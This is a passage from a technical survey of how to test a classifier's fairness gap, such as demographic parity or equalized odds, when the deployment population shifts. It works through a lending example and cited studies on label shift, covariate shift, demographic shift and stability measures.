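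The theorem is about a gap of exactly zero, but a deployer usually allows some tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.05, the lending classifier passes if the two base rates differ by no more than $0.05/0.6$, or about eight percentage points.

In simulated data, Asiaee and Aryan varied the two base rates from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1. The equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03. The demographic parity gap ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2, close to what the formula predicted from the source data. They also resampled the Adult income data to produce different base rates for women and men. The demographic parity gap was 0.149 with base rates of 0.20 and 0.25, and 0.189 with base rates of 0.15 and 0.40.

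The formula doesn't easily explain this second increase. If a classifier picks out high earners 50 percentage points more often than low earners in both groups, the gap should grow by 0.10, not 0.04. A much smaller difference between the two rates would explain the gaps but wouldn't fit the classifier's accuracy of about 85%, so something besides the base rates probably changed between the two settings. The researchers also constructed these shifts to satisfy their assumption, so the experiments can't show how often real populations change this way.

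### An exact test at the endpoints

A tester doesn't know the future base rates but may be able to state an interval for each. The difference between the acceptance rates is

$$f_1+b_1(t_1-f_1)-f_2-b_2(t_2-f_2),$$

which changes along a straight line when either base rate moves. Its highest and lowest values therefore lie at the ends of the intervals. With two groups, the tester calculates the gap for the four combinations of endpoints and keeps the largest.

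If each base rate in the lending example can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, acceptance rates run from 0.44 to 0.56. The worst-case gap is 0.12, which occurs when one group's base rate is 0.6 and the other's is 0.4. This value is exact, because a population with those base rates belongs to the shift set. Unlike the certificate of Kang and colleagues, which assumes equal base rates, the test covers populations whose base rates differ.

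The calculation needs only each person's group, true label and decision, so it works for any classifier, as Barrainkua and colleagues wanted, without queries, gradients or features. A tester can easily account for sampling error by adding two standard errors to the estimated worst-case difference. With 1,000 evaluation cases split evenly between groups and labels, the standard error is about 0.026 and the resulting bound is about 0.17.

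The assumption about features makes a large difference. Raising a base rate from 0.5 to 0.6 gives each repayer 1.2 times the old weight. If the tester instead allowed every reweighting up to 1.2 times, the worst-case demographic parity gap would be 0.20, and the worst-case equalized odds gap would rise from zero to 0.20.

The result now depends on how well the classifier separates repayers from defaulters, and for demographic parity, better separation makes the worst-case gap larger. A perfect classifier has $t-f=1$, so its acceptance rate always equals the base rate. With the same intervals, its worst-case gap is 0.20, compared with 0.12 for the lending classifier, so only the lending classifier would pass at a tolerance of 0.15.

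The tester can check the minimum accuracy at the same endpoints, because a group's error rate, $b(1-t)+(1-b)f$, is also linear in the base rate. If the groups' shares of the population may change too, the tester adds the endpoints of the shares' intervals, because the overall error rate is an average of the groups' error rates weighted by their shares.

Once the bank has applications from the new region, it can narrow the intervals before it knows who repays. If the classifier accepts 38% of group 2's new applicants, the formula implies a base rate of $(0.38-0.2)/0.6=0.3$. The bank can measure the demographic parity gap directly by comparing the new acceptance rates, so the estimated base rates are more useful for predicting the error rate.

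Asiaee and Aryan also use them to set new approval thresholds for each group. On simulated data, this reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. But the equalized odds gap rose from 0.03 to about 0.15, so a deployer who adjusts the thresholds has to test the classifier again.

### A separate limit for each group

The bounds of Chen and colleagues come from a more general framework, in which the tester chooses how to measure the shift and sets a separate limit $B_g$ for each group $g$. A lender that expects changes mainly in group 2 can give that group a larger limit. If each unit of shift in group $g$ can add at most $L_g$ to the gap, then every target within the limits satisfies

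$$\Delta(Q)\le\Delta(P)+\sum_g L_gB_g.$$

For label shift, Chen and colleagues measure the shift by the change in a group's base rate. With two groups, the bound becomes

$$\Delta_{DP}(Q)\le\Delta_{DP}(P)+B_1|t_1-f_1|+B_2|t_2-f_2|.$$

This formula counts each pair of groups once. Their general definition of the gap counts each pair twice, so the bound would be too low under that definition.

When both base rates can move equally far up and down, the formula and the endpoint test give the same result, which is 0.12 in the lending example with limits of 0.1. The endpoint test gives a tighter bound if the tester knows the direction of the change. If both base rates can fall from 0.5 to 0.3 but can't rise, the worst-case gap is still 0.12. The formula gives 0.24 because it also covers the case where one base rate rises to 0.7 while the other falls to 0.3.

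For covariate shift, the framework measures how unevenly the target weights each kind of applicant. If $\omega_g(x)$ is the frequency of features $x$ in group $g$ of the target divided by their frequency in the source, and $p_g$ is the group's acceptance rate in the source, then

$$\Delta_{DP}(Q)\le\Delta_{DP}(P)+\sum_g\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)\,\mathrm{Var}(\omega_g)}.$$

The change in a group's acceptance rate equals the covariance between the weights and the decisions. This covariance can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, which is the square root in the formula.

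This bound is much less precise. In the regional example, raising the city's share of a group from 0.5 to 0.625 gives city applicants a weight of 1.25 and rural applicants a weight of 0.75. The variance of the weights is 0.0625, so each group adds 0.125 and the bound is 0.25, compared with a true worst case of 0.05 if only the regional mix could change. The bound is larger because it also covers the case where the higher weights fall exactly on the approved applicants of one group and the refused applicants of the other.

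Assuming covariate shift can't prevent this, because it fixes only the chance of repayment, and demographic parity doesn't depend on repayment. A named kind of change sharpens the test only if it restricts something that affects the chosen fairness gap. Equal opportunity does depend on repayment, and Chen and colleagues derive a separate geometric bound for it. They bound the true positive rate in each group and take the largest difference those bounds allow.

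### A comparison with census data

To compare the bounds with real changes, Chen and colleagues used about 1.6 million US census records from the 50 states between 2014 and 2018. The classifiers used features such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The groups were women and men, and the researchers tried a range of decision thresholds for each. They then applied the classifiers from one state to another in the same year, and from 2014 to 2018 in the same state.

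The researchers first used a statistical test to see which variables had shifted. Between states, features such as race and weekly working hours had shifted far more than the income label. Between years, the label had shifted more, with a score of 0.1, while every feature scored less than 0.01. They therefore applied the covariate-shift bounds to changes between states and the label-shift bound to changes over time.

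From 2014 to 2018, the label-shift bound correctly exceeded the actual increase in the demographic parity gap and was of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the demographic parity bound was useful only for some thresholds, while the equal opportunity bound correctly exceeded the actual change and was tighter for more accurate classifiers.

The results for shifts over time are encouraging because nobody constructed those shifts to fit the theory. However, the researchers chose the kind of shift by examining the target data, which a tester can't do before deployment. If they had applied the label-shift bound to a move between states, where the features changed most, the comparison could have turned out differently.

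### Changes in the shares of other groups

If only the shares of the compared groups change, the gap between them stays the same, but a change in the share of another group can affect it. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, consider cases such as a classifier that must treat races equally while the proportion of women among applicants changes. They assume that everything else, including the racial mix, stays the same among women and among men. The user states either the new proportions or an interval for each.

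Their algorithm, Shifty, works as follows.

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate classifier on the first part, with a penalty for classifiers that look unfair under the expected shifts.
3. Reweight the second part to match the new proportions and calculate an upper confidence limit for the unfairness of the candidate.
4. If the proportions are known only as intervals, search the intervals for the highest confidence limit.
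5. Return the candidate if this limit is within the tolerance. Otherwise return no model.

The guarantee comes entirely from the last three steps, so a tester can apply them to a finished classifier, however it was trained. If they return no model, the classifier may be unfair, or there may be too little data to show that it is fair.

The search in the fourth step has to cover the whole interval. Suppose 80% of city applicants belong to group 1 and 80% of rural applicants belong to group 2, and the classifier accepts 60% of city applicants and 40% of rural applicants in both groups. The demographic parity gap is 0.107 when city applicants make up 30% or 70% of the total, but 0.12 when they make up half. With a tolerance of 0.11, a tester who checked only the endpoints of a 30% to 70% interval would approve a classifier that fails in the middle. The endpoint rule for base rates doesn't apply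 here because each group's regional mix changes nonlinearly with the city's share of all applicants.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult data, comparing the treatment of black and white people as the proportions of women and men changed. They also tested it on the records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university, where the classifier used entrance exam scores to predict whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0. In that test they compared the treatment of women and men as the racial mix changed. For both tests they drew the training and deployment data from a fixed population in known proportions, so the assumption about the shift was guaranteed to hold.

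Shifty's classifiers stayed fair after the shift, while those from existing fair-training algorithms sometimes became unfair, even when the algorithms guaranteed fairness for an unchanged population. With enough training data, Shifty nearly always returned a model, and its classifiers were as accurate as those trained without fairness guarantees. These results support the reweighting method, but the version in the experiments used Student's t-test, whose confidence limits are only approximate unless the data are normally distributed. The researchers recommend other confidence limits when there are few cases.

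Shifty can reject an unfair candidate but does not repair it. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compares Shifty with a method that adjusts the training data to the expected shift and trains a new classifier. Even when Shifty had the exact target distribution, the retrained classifiers were fairer and about as accurate. This matters little to a tester, since the classifier is already finished, but a developer whose classifier fails may need to retrain it instead of searching the existing candidates for a better one.

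### Changing how one variable depends on others

The parametric shifts of Thams and colleagues let a tester describe a change in behaviour, such as a new policy on laboratory tests. In their example, doctors order a test for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. The model uses the test order as a sign of disease, so its accuracy depends on the ordering policy.

Thams and colleagues express each patient's probability $p$ of being tested as log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which are $-1$ for healthy patients and 1 for sick ones. Adding a number $\delta$ to the log-odds changes the testing policy. With $\delta=1$ for everyone, doctors test 50% of healthy patients and 88% of sick ones. The person evaluating the classifier can use a separate $\delta$ for each kind of patient, or describe changes in several variables at once, and then limits the length of the vector formed by the $\delta$ values.

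Limiting the test to named kinds of change keeps the worst case plausible. Without this limit, the worst policy would be to test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The search for the worst conditional subpopulation returns this policy whenever the tester allows a subpopulation smaller than 27%. With parametric shifts, the tester can allow a general rise in testing while limiting how differently doctors test sick and healthy patients.

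Searching for the worst $\delta$ by reweighting the evaluation data is hard, and the weights can become extreme, so Thams and colleagues approximate the average loss near the source by a quadratic function:

$$\mathcal L(\delta)\approx \mathcal L(0)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The vector $g$ contains the slopes of the loss at the source, and the matrix $H$ contains its curvature. Both can be estimated from the evaluation data. In the laboratory example, the slope for a general rise in testing is the covariance between the loss and test orders, calculated separately among healthy and sick patients and then averaged. If the model is wrong more often on tested patients than on untested patients of the same health, the slope is positive, so more testing raises the loss. Specialised algorithms can quickly find the maximum of this quadratic within a limit on the length of $\delta$.

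The approximation is good for small shifts. Thams and colleagues prove a bound on its error that grows with the square of the shift and with how much the curvature changes over the shift. In the simplest case, a uniform change of $\delta$ in the log-odds of one binary variable with a loss between 0 and 1, bounding the third derivative limits the error to $|\delta|^3/48$, which is about 0.02 at $\delta=1$ and 0.17 at $\delta=2$. A tester who wants a certificate must add allowances for both this error and sampling error to the result.

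The main experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Thams and colleagues trained an image generator on it to create new faces with chosen attributes, such as baldness, glasses or lipstick. They trained a classifier to predict gender from the generated faces. The shifts changed how often each attribute occurred given the others, with 31 parameters in total and a length limit of 2. The researchers repeated the search on 100 evaluation samples and checked each result on new images with the shifted attributes.

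| Average over 100 samples | Quadratic approximation | Search by reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the shift | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy under the worst shift found | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| Actual accuracy under that shift | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Computing time | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The quadratic approximation found a more damaging shift in 96 of the 100 samples, and its predictions were closer to the actual accuracy. The reweighting search tended to choose shifts that looked bad only because of chance features of the sample.

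In one typical case, the worst shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. None of 400 random shifts of the same length reduced accuracy as much. At a length limit of 8, accuracy fell by an average of 23 percentage points. Because the images were artificial, the researchers could confirm the effect of each shift, but the experiment doesn't show whether real changes would follow the same attributes.

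To test fairness, the tester can make the same substitution as with the Worst-Case Sampler, so that the average loss becomes the difference in acceptance rates between groups. This works only if the parametric shift leaves the proportion of each group unchanged. Otherwise the tester has to calculate each group's acceptance rate separately.

### When the real change is of another kind

A sharper bound does not protect against a change that the tester left out. Thams and colleagues warn that such an omission can make the worst case look too favourable and mislead the deployer. Giguere and colleagues say that their guarantees may fail if the assumption about the shift is wrong or the real proportions fall outside the stated intervals.

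In the lending example, the effect of a change can depend heavily on its cause. Suppose a recession lowers group 2's base rate from 0.5 to 0.3, but the same people apply with the same features. Of the 250 applicants in the group who would have repaid, 100 now default. The classifier still approves 80 of those 100, and the group's acceptance rate stays at 0.5. But the group now has 350 defaulters, and the classifier approves 130 of them, so the false positive rate rises from 0.2 to 0.37.

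| Why group 2's base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer repayers and more defaulters apply, with unchanged features in each category | 0.12 | 0 |
| The same people apply, but more of them default | 0 | 0.17 |

The base rate falls equally far in both cases, so a tester who correctly predicts the size of the change but not its kind would monitor the wrong gap. Because equalized odds needs no adjustment under their assumption, Asiaee and Aryan recommend it to deployers who expect base rates to change. However, it is the criterion that fails in a recession of this kind.

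Real changes may also fit an assumption only roughly. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, trained classifiers whose overall acceptance rate should stay nearly the same when the racial mix changes. If only a group's share of the population changes, the overall rate changes linearly with that share, with a slope equal to the demographic parity gap. They trained on California census data and applied the classifier to 11 other states. Its acceptance rate stayed closer to the intended level than those of competing methods, but it still varied from state to state. The researchers attribute this variation to differences between the states that the theory does not allow for.

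Several kinds of change can also occur together. Chen and colleagues point out that a tester can't simply add their bounds for covariate shift and label shift. The second bound would start from the population that exists after the first change, and the tester has no data on that population.

A lender with records from earlier years can at least check whether the assumption failed in the past. If a group's true or false positive rate changed when its base rate did, the features of its repayers or defaulters also changed. Stable rates are weaker evidence that the assumption will hold, because the next change may have a different cause.

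The tester can also allow for some error in the assumption. The formula $b\,t+(1-b)\,f$ gives the acceptance rate in every population, whatever caused the change. It is linear in each of its three quantities, so if each can vary over an interval, the worst case is still at the endpoints. Suppose base rates in the lending example can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, true positive rates between 0.75 and 0.85, and false positive rates between 0.15 and 0.25. The highest acceptance rate is then 0.61 and the lowest is 0.39, so the worst-case demographic parity gap grows from 0.12 to 0.22. This larger bound covers any combination of changes that keeps the rates within those intervals. The method does not help with equalized odds, because a tester who sets limits on the true and false positive rates has already assumed how large the gap can be.

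## How large a shift to test against

At a tolerance of 0.1, the lending classifier passes on every subpopulation that makes up at least 95% of each group. It fails if the tester lowers that share to 90%. The tester can't determine which share is right from the evaluation data, because they come from the source alone. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, conclude that researchers have to make assumptions about the kind and degree of shift. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call a principled choice of shift size a long-standing open problem. The tester can use outside information to choose a size, or instead look for the smallest shift that makes the classifier exceed the tolerance.

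### Sampling error and real change

Many papers use the word "radius" both for an allowance for sampling error and for an allowance for real change. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, keep the two apart. If $\theta$ is the true value of some quantity in a population and $\hat\theta$ is its estimate from a sample, the difference between the estimates from two populations is

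$$\hat\theta_Q-\hat\theta_P=\big[\hat\theta_Q-\theta(Q)\big]+\big[\theta(Q)-\theta(P)\big]+\big[\theta(P)-\hat\theta_P\big].$$

The outer terms are sampling errors, which shrink as the samples grow. The middle term is the real difference between the populations, and more data won't reduce it.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most guarantees for distributionally robust optimisation require a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Such a radius protects against overfitting the sample, but it can't cover a noticeable shift.

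Li, Mao and colleagues also study the effect of training a model with too small a radius. In their bound, if the target lies outside the shift set, the loss increases at most in proportion to the target's distance from the set. The bound requires a loss that changes gradually as the features change. Decisions don't change gradually, so the bound doesn't apply to a fairness test. In the bell-curve example with $q=1$, a tester who allows for no shift can miss a gap of 0.05 when the average movement is 0.0008.

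### Using past changes

A lender with records from several years can measure how far its applicants shifted from each year to the next and use the largest change as the shift size. This assumes that the next change will come from the same process as the earlier ones. If every ordering of the changes is also equally likely, the chance that the next change exceeds all $k$ earlier ones is $1/(k+1)$. Five years of records contain four yearly changes, so the chance is 20%. Reducing it to 5% would take twenty years of records. The shift caused by moving into a new region comes from a different process, so differences between existing regions are a better guide to its size.

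Sampling error makes past changes look larger than they were. Suppose the lender sorts applicants into 100 equally common types and compares 1,000 applicants from each of two years. Even if the population stayed the same, the Hellinger distance between the samples would be about 0.16. The distance between two random samples from the same year shows how much of the measured change is noise.

The lender could instead record how the fairness gap of an earlier classifier changed. *How Robust is Your Fairness? (2022)*, for example, reports that two methods of fair training reduced the equalized odds gap on the Adult income data, but that on census data from 2015 the resulting classifiers were almost as unfair as one trained without regard to fairness. However, a new classifier may rely on other features and respond differently, so it is safer to carry over the change in the population.

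Several methods from 2026 calibrate the radius on observed data, though for optimisation problems, not fairness tests. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measures how far past outcomes fell from their forecasts and sets the radius to a high quantile of that error, given current conditions, so the radius can grow in turbulent periods. But each error is for a single outcome, so it includes ordinary randomness as well as shift.

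*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) starts from a radius with two parts, one that shrinks as historical data accumulate and one that reflects how badly the fitted model matched the past. The method then uses only past data to adjust the radius towards a target of 0.90. The paper calls this "an empirical tuning rule", so a fairness test that set its shift size this way could not claim 90% confidence of covering the target.

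A lender with data from several regions could borrow a rule from *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026). In its experiments, each data source has a set around it whose radius is at least the distance from that source to a kind of average of all the sources. This guarantees that the sets overlap, but not that they contain a new region, which may be further from the average than any region in the data.

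### Predicting hidden changes from visible ones

Before deployment in a new region, a bank may have applications from it but no repayment records. Jin and colleagues found that visible changes can help predict hidden ones. They analysed 680 studies from 65 sites, in two projects where laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. For each pair of sites they compared two quantities:

- the covariate shift, which is the typical difference in participants' average characteristics, such as age and education, measured in standard deviations;
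- the conditional shift, which is the part of the difference in results that those characteristics don't explain, also in standard deviations.

Adjusting for the characteristics did not make predictions for a new site reliable, but the conditional shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift. If the same held for lending, and the features in the new region differed from the source by a tenth of a standard deviation, the repayment rate would usually differ from what the features predict by at most a tenth of its own standard deviation. At a base rate of 0.5, that is five percentage points.

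Prediction intervals based on this pattern covered the new results as often as they should. Worst-case intervals did too, but they were much wider, even though the researchers had calibrated them on the real shifts. The differences between these sites were therefore milder than a worst-case analysis assumes. Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random causes change the population.

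They limit their conclusion to settings where people try to keep conditions the same. It might not hold if one study recruited students and the next recruited middle-aged people. A bank that opens a branch for a new kind of customer makes a similar change. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) tested models of shift on one of the same projects and on income data from US states. The differences between states were the hardest to model, and the income data resemble lending data more closely than the experiments do.

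A small trial in the new region would provide more direct evidence of the shift's size. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, states that this size can't be known without prior knowledge and estimates it from a few cases in the target environment. A few cases are not enough to measure a fairness gap precisely. Even with 50 applicants from each group, the measured difference in acceptance rates has a standard error of about 0.1.

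### Choosing whom to protect

Li and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ to the share of the smallest group the deployer wants to protect, which is how they chose 5% in the warfarin study. A deployer with no such group in mind might decide to protect every subpopulation of at least 20%.

This choice requires no forecast because it reflects whom the deployer cares about. But it covers a future population only if that population resembles some subpopulation of the chosen size. It also works poorly when reweighting is unrestricted. At $\alpha=0.05$ within each group, the lending classifier's worst-case demographic parity gap is 1. If only the regional mix can change, the gap is at most 0.2, even when one group comes entirely from the city and the other entirely from the countryside.

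Small shares also require more data. The error bounds of Li and colleagues grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share. With 500 applicants per group, a 5% share is 25 people, and an acceptance rate measured on 25 people has a standard error of about 0.1.

### Asking experts about each feature

Experts may find it easier to say how far incomes could fall than to choose a Wasserstein radius. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) turns such statements into transport costs. For each numerical feature, an expert or an analyst with historical data supplies an interval $u$ and the probability $\rho$ that the change will stay within it. The cost of moving the feature by one unit is then

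$$\gamma=\frac{-\log(1-\rho)}{u}.$$

Suppose a loan officer is 90% sure that an applicant's income will change by less than $5,000, and equally sure that time in the current job will change by less than a year. A $5,000 change in income and a one-year change in job time then have the same transport cost, 2.3. For a feature with $C$ categories, the transport cost of switching from one category to another is $\log\big(\rho(C-1)/(1-\rho)\big)$, where $\rho$ is the probability of staying in the same category. If the officer is 95% sure that a renter will still be renting, a switch to owning has a transport cost of 2.9, the same as a $6,400 change in income. The tester can use these estimates to justify the relative scales of the features, which the Wasserstein distance does not specify.

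The radius is $-\log\theta$, so a move whose distance equals the radius is $\theta$ times as likely as no change. The calculation adds up the distances for each feature, which amounts to assuming that the features change independently. In a recession, people lose income and jobs together, so the method would underestimate how likely that combination is, and the resulting radius could be too small.

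Limits set by experts also have to match the way the test measures distance. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts (2025)* added noise to images and changed some labels. The researchers knew the size of these changes, so they could directly choose a radius for a distance that describes them. They saw no obvious radius for a divergence based on reweighting and thought they would need trial and error to find one.

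### The smallest shift that breaks the tolerance

A tester who can't defend any particular shift size can report the size at which the classifier starts to fail. Li and colleagues do this for worst-case loss. With $R_\alpha$ for the worst-case loss, as before, and $\bar\ell$ for the largest acceptable loss, they define

$$\alpha^*=\inf\{\alpha:\ R_\alpha\le\bar\ell\}.$$

Every subpopulation larger than $\alpha^*$ has an acceptable loss. A small $\alpha^*$ is good, while a value near 1 means the model fails on a large majority of the population.

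For a fairness test, the worst-case gap replaces $R_\alpha$ and the tolerance replaces $\bar\ell$. With unrestricted reweighting, the lending classifier's worst-case demographic parity gap is $1/\alpha-1$, as derived earlier. Setting this equal to 0.1 gives

$$\alpha^*=\frac{1}{1.1}\approx0.91.$$

Leaving out about 9% of each group is therefore enough. With 500 applicants per group, dropping 45 refused applicants from group 1 and 45 approved applicants from group 2 produces a gap of 0.099, and dropping 46 from each produces 0.101.

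Sampling error weakens the claim the tester can support. If the tester has 1,000 evaluation cases and adds two standard errors to the gap, the bound reaches 0.1 at a share of about 0.97. The tester can then vouch for the classifier only against subpopulations that leave out about 3% or less of each group.

Namkoong and colleagues measure the smallest shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{Q}{P}\right],$$

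which is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite when $Q$ contains cases that $P$ lacks. For a cost $R$ and a threshold $y$, they define stability as the smallest divergence at which the average cost reaches $y$. It equals

$$I_y=\max_{\lambda}\left\{\lambda y-\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda R}\big]\right\}.$$

The worst target multiplies each case's weight by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$, which favours costly cases.

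In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) had already proposed a closely related measure for statistical findings. The s-value is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the smallest divergence that brings a parameter, such as a treatment effect, to zero. It ranges from 0 to 1, and values near 1 mean that a tiny shift could reverse the finding. They illustrate it with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same regression slope and the same p-value. The s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0, so no reweighting can change the sign of the last two slopes. If only the distribution of the explanatory variable can change, the first dataset's s-value also falls to 0.

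For a fairness test, the parameter is the tolerance minus the gap. In the lending example, all the measures give the same smallest shift, in which group 1's acceptance rate rises to 55% and group 2's falls to 45%.

| Measure | Value at which the gap reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Threshold share $\alpha^*$ | 0.91 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.035 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.005 |
| s-value | 0.995 |

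Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, though they say the threshold should depend on the shift one expects. Their rule is of little use for the lending classifier, which would count as unstable at every tolerance up to about 0.9 because acceptance rates respond strongly to unrestricted reweighting.

### What changes when the target is a gap

Namkoong and colleagues work with an average loss, but a fairness gap is a difference between two rates, and either group may have the higher one. A shift that raises both acceptance rates equally leaves the gap unchanged, so the stability of the average loss doesn't measure the stability of the gap. If the groups' shares of the population can change, each rate is also a ratio. Gupta and Rothenhäusler warn that the search for the smallest shift may then be non-convex, and that software may return a shift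 that isn't the smallest, which would make the classifier look more stable than it is. In their shortcut for such parameters, a high s-value proves instability, but a low one is inconclusive.

For demographic parity with fixed group shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the tester can avoid this problem by solving

$$\min_{q_1-q_2=\tau}\ \pi_1D(q_1\|p_1)+\pi_2D(q_2\|p_2),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the current acceptance rates, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the new ones, and $D$ is the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. This is a search over one number. The tester then swaps the groups and keeps the smaller result.

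Switching to a gap also removes a statistical difficulty. Namkoong and colleagues prove a limit on how fast any estimator of stability can converge when the probability of a cost above $t$ falls roughly like $e^{-\sigma t}$. For moderate thresholds $y$, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, as for an ordinary average. Once $\sigma y$ reaches $2a$, where $a$ is a constant between 0.5 and 1 that describes the tail, the error shrinks only like $n^{-a/(\sigma y)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With $\sigma=1$, $a=0.9$ and a threshold of 4, halving the error takes about 22 times as much data instead of four times. The slowdown occurs because stability depends on very costly cases that rarely appear in a sample. Approvals and refusals have no such tail, so it doesn't affect a demographic parity gap.

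### Reweighting and moving cases together

The Kullback–Leibler measures cannot cover new kinds of applicants. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, let the tester move cases and reweight them at the same time. If a case moves from $\hat z$ to $z$ and its weight changes from 1 to $w$, the cost is

$$\theta_1\,w\,d(z,\hat z)+\theta_2\,(w\log w-w+1),$$

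where $d$ is the squared distance between the old and new features. Stability is the lowest average cost at which the loss reaches a threshold. An infinite $\theta_1$ forbids movement and leads back to the two earlier measures, while an infinite $\theta_2$ forbids reweighting.

If the tester allows only movement, the sorted list from the Wasserstein audit also gives the smallest shift that produces a given fairness gap. In the example with ten applicants, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 takes one crossing. The shortest crossing has a length of 0.1, so the smallest Wasserstein distance with $q=1$ is $0.1/10 = 0.01$.

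Blanchet and colleagues compared three neural networks that predict income in California. They trained one in the usual way, one to withstand small changes in the features, and one to give more weight to cases with high losses. Both special methods produced more stable networks than ordinary training. The network trained to withstand feature changes was the most stable when the test put a small penalty on moving the features, while the one that gave more weight to high losses was the most stable when the penalty on reweighting cases was small. Blanchet and colleagues found the same pattern for public health insurance and for the deaths of COVID-19 patients in Brazil. A tester who reports the smallest shift does not have to choose a radius, but the ranking still depends on the penalties $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that the tester chooses.

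They also measured how sensitive the models were to each feature by letting only that feature shift. Two income models were notably sensitive to whether a person was recorded as American Indian. One of them, a neural network, was 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate for the racial group where it did worst. Training it to withstand shifts in this feature raised its accuracy for the worst group. The method measures errors, not gaps between groups, so it can suggest where to look for unfairness but can't replace a fairness test.

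### Comparing classifiers and judging the result

The best evidence that such measures help choose between models comes from a US health survey. Namkoong and colleagues trained three models on 2015 data to predict whether people with low incomes had recently visited a doctor. They calculated the smallest change in a set of core variables, such as employment and health status, that would raise the error rate to 44%. Then they applied the models to later surveys, up to 2018.

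| Model | Error in 2015 | Stability | Performance in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.64 | Much worse |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 | About the same |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 | About the same |

The boosted trees had the lowest error in 2015, but they were the least stable model and the only one to deteriorate badly. They relied too much on the number of home visits by health professionals, which changed over the years. The random forest's stability was much closer to theirs than to logistic regression's, yet it held up as well as logistic regression. In this case, stability identified the worst model but did not predict how much the models' deterioration would differ.

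For fairness, the comparison is useful only if the tester restricts the shift. With unrestricted reweighting, $\alpha^*$ usually ranks classifiers by their ordinary gap, as the worst-case gap does. Suppose instead that only the regional mix can change, and that the lending classifier and a second classifier both have an ordinary gap of zero. The first approves 60% of city applicants and 40% of rural ones, so its worst-case gap reaches 0.1 at $\alpha^*=0.67$. The second approves 55% and 45%, so its gap never exceeds 0.1, whatever the mix, and its $\alpha^*$ is zero.

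Someone still has to decide whether the smallest damaging shift is plausible. Namkoong and colleagues compare this with the debate over smoking and lung cancer, in which researchers accepted that smoking was the cause partly because an unrecorded factor would have needed an unrealistically strong effect to explain the link. To make a similar judgement, a lender has to know what the shift consists of as well as its size. At $\alpha^*=0.67$, the city supplies 75% of one group's applicants and 25% of the other's. The lender can reasonably consider such a split unlikely if the city's share of each group has stayed between 45% and 55% for a decade, but not if group 2's main employer is about to leave the city.

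## From a worst-case estimate to a decision to deploy

A worst-case gap calculated at a defensible shift size is still an estimate, because it comes from a sample. Suppose the lender has 200 evaluation cases from each group and tests the lending classifier against every subpopulation that makes up at least 95% of each group. If the classifier approves half of the cases in each group, the estimated worst-case gap is 0.053. A second sample of the same size from the same population could easily show a difference of 0.05 between the groups' acceptance rates, which would raise the estimate to 0.105. With a tolerance of 0.1, the same classifier would pass on the first sample and fail on the second.

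A statistical test handles this uncertainty by starting from a default answer, the null hypothesis, and rejecting it only on strong evidence. In a fairness test, the default can be that the classifier is fair or that it is unsafe. These defaults lead to opposite decisions when data are scarce.

### Tests that presume fairness

*A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2020) and *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (Si, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) describe tests that presume the classifier is fair in the source population. Each test finds the distribution closest to the evaluation data under which the gap is exactly zero, a step called projection, and measures how far the data lie from it. The test rejects the presumption of fairness when this distance is too large for chance to explain the measured gap.

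For approvals and refusals, the projection reverses the knapsack problem from the Wasserstein audit by finding the smallest total movement that closes the gap. In the example with ten applicants, the approval rates were 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the refused applicant in group 2 nearest to the decision boundary is 0.15 away, and every approved applicant in group 1 is further from it. Moving that one person across the boundary closes the gap, so the projection distance is $0.15/10=0.015$.

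The test multiplies this distance by the number of cases $n$ and compares the result with a threshold. Even a fair classifier shows a gap of roughly $1/\sqrt n$ by chance. Closing that gap requires moving about $\sqrt n$ applicants across the decision boundary, each by about $1/\sqrt n$, so the product stays about the same size as $n$ grows. Si and colleagues prove that for a single criterion it approaches a constant times a chi-squared variable (the square of a standard normal variable). The constant depends on how many applicants are near the boundary.

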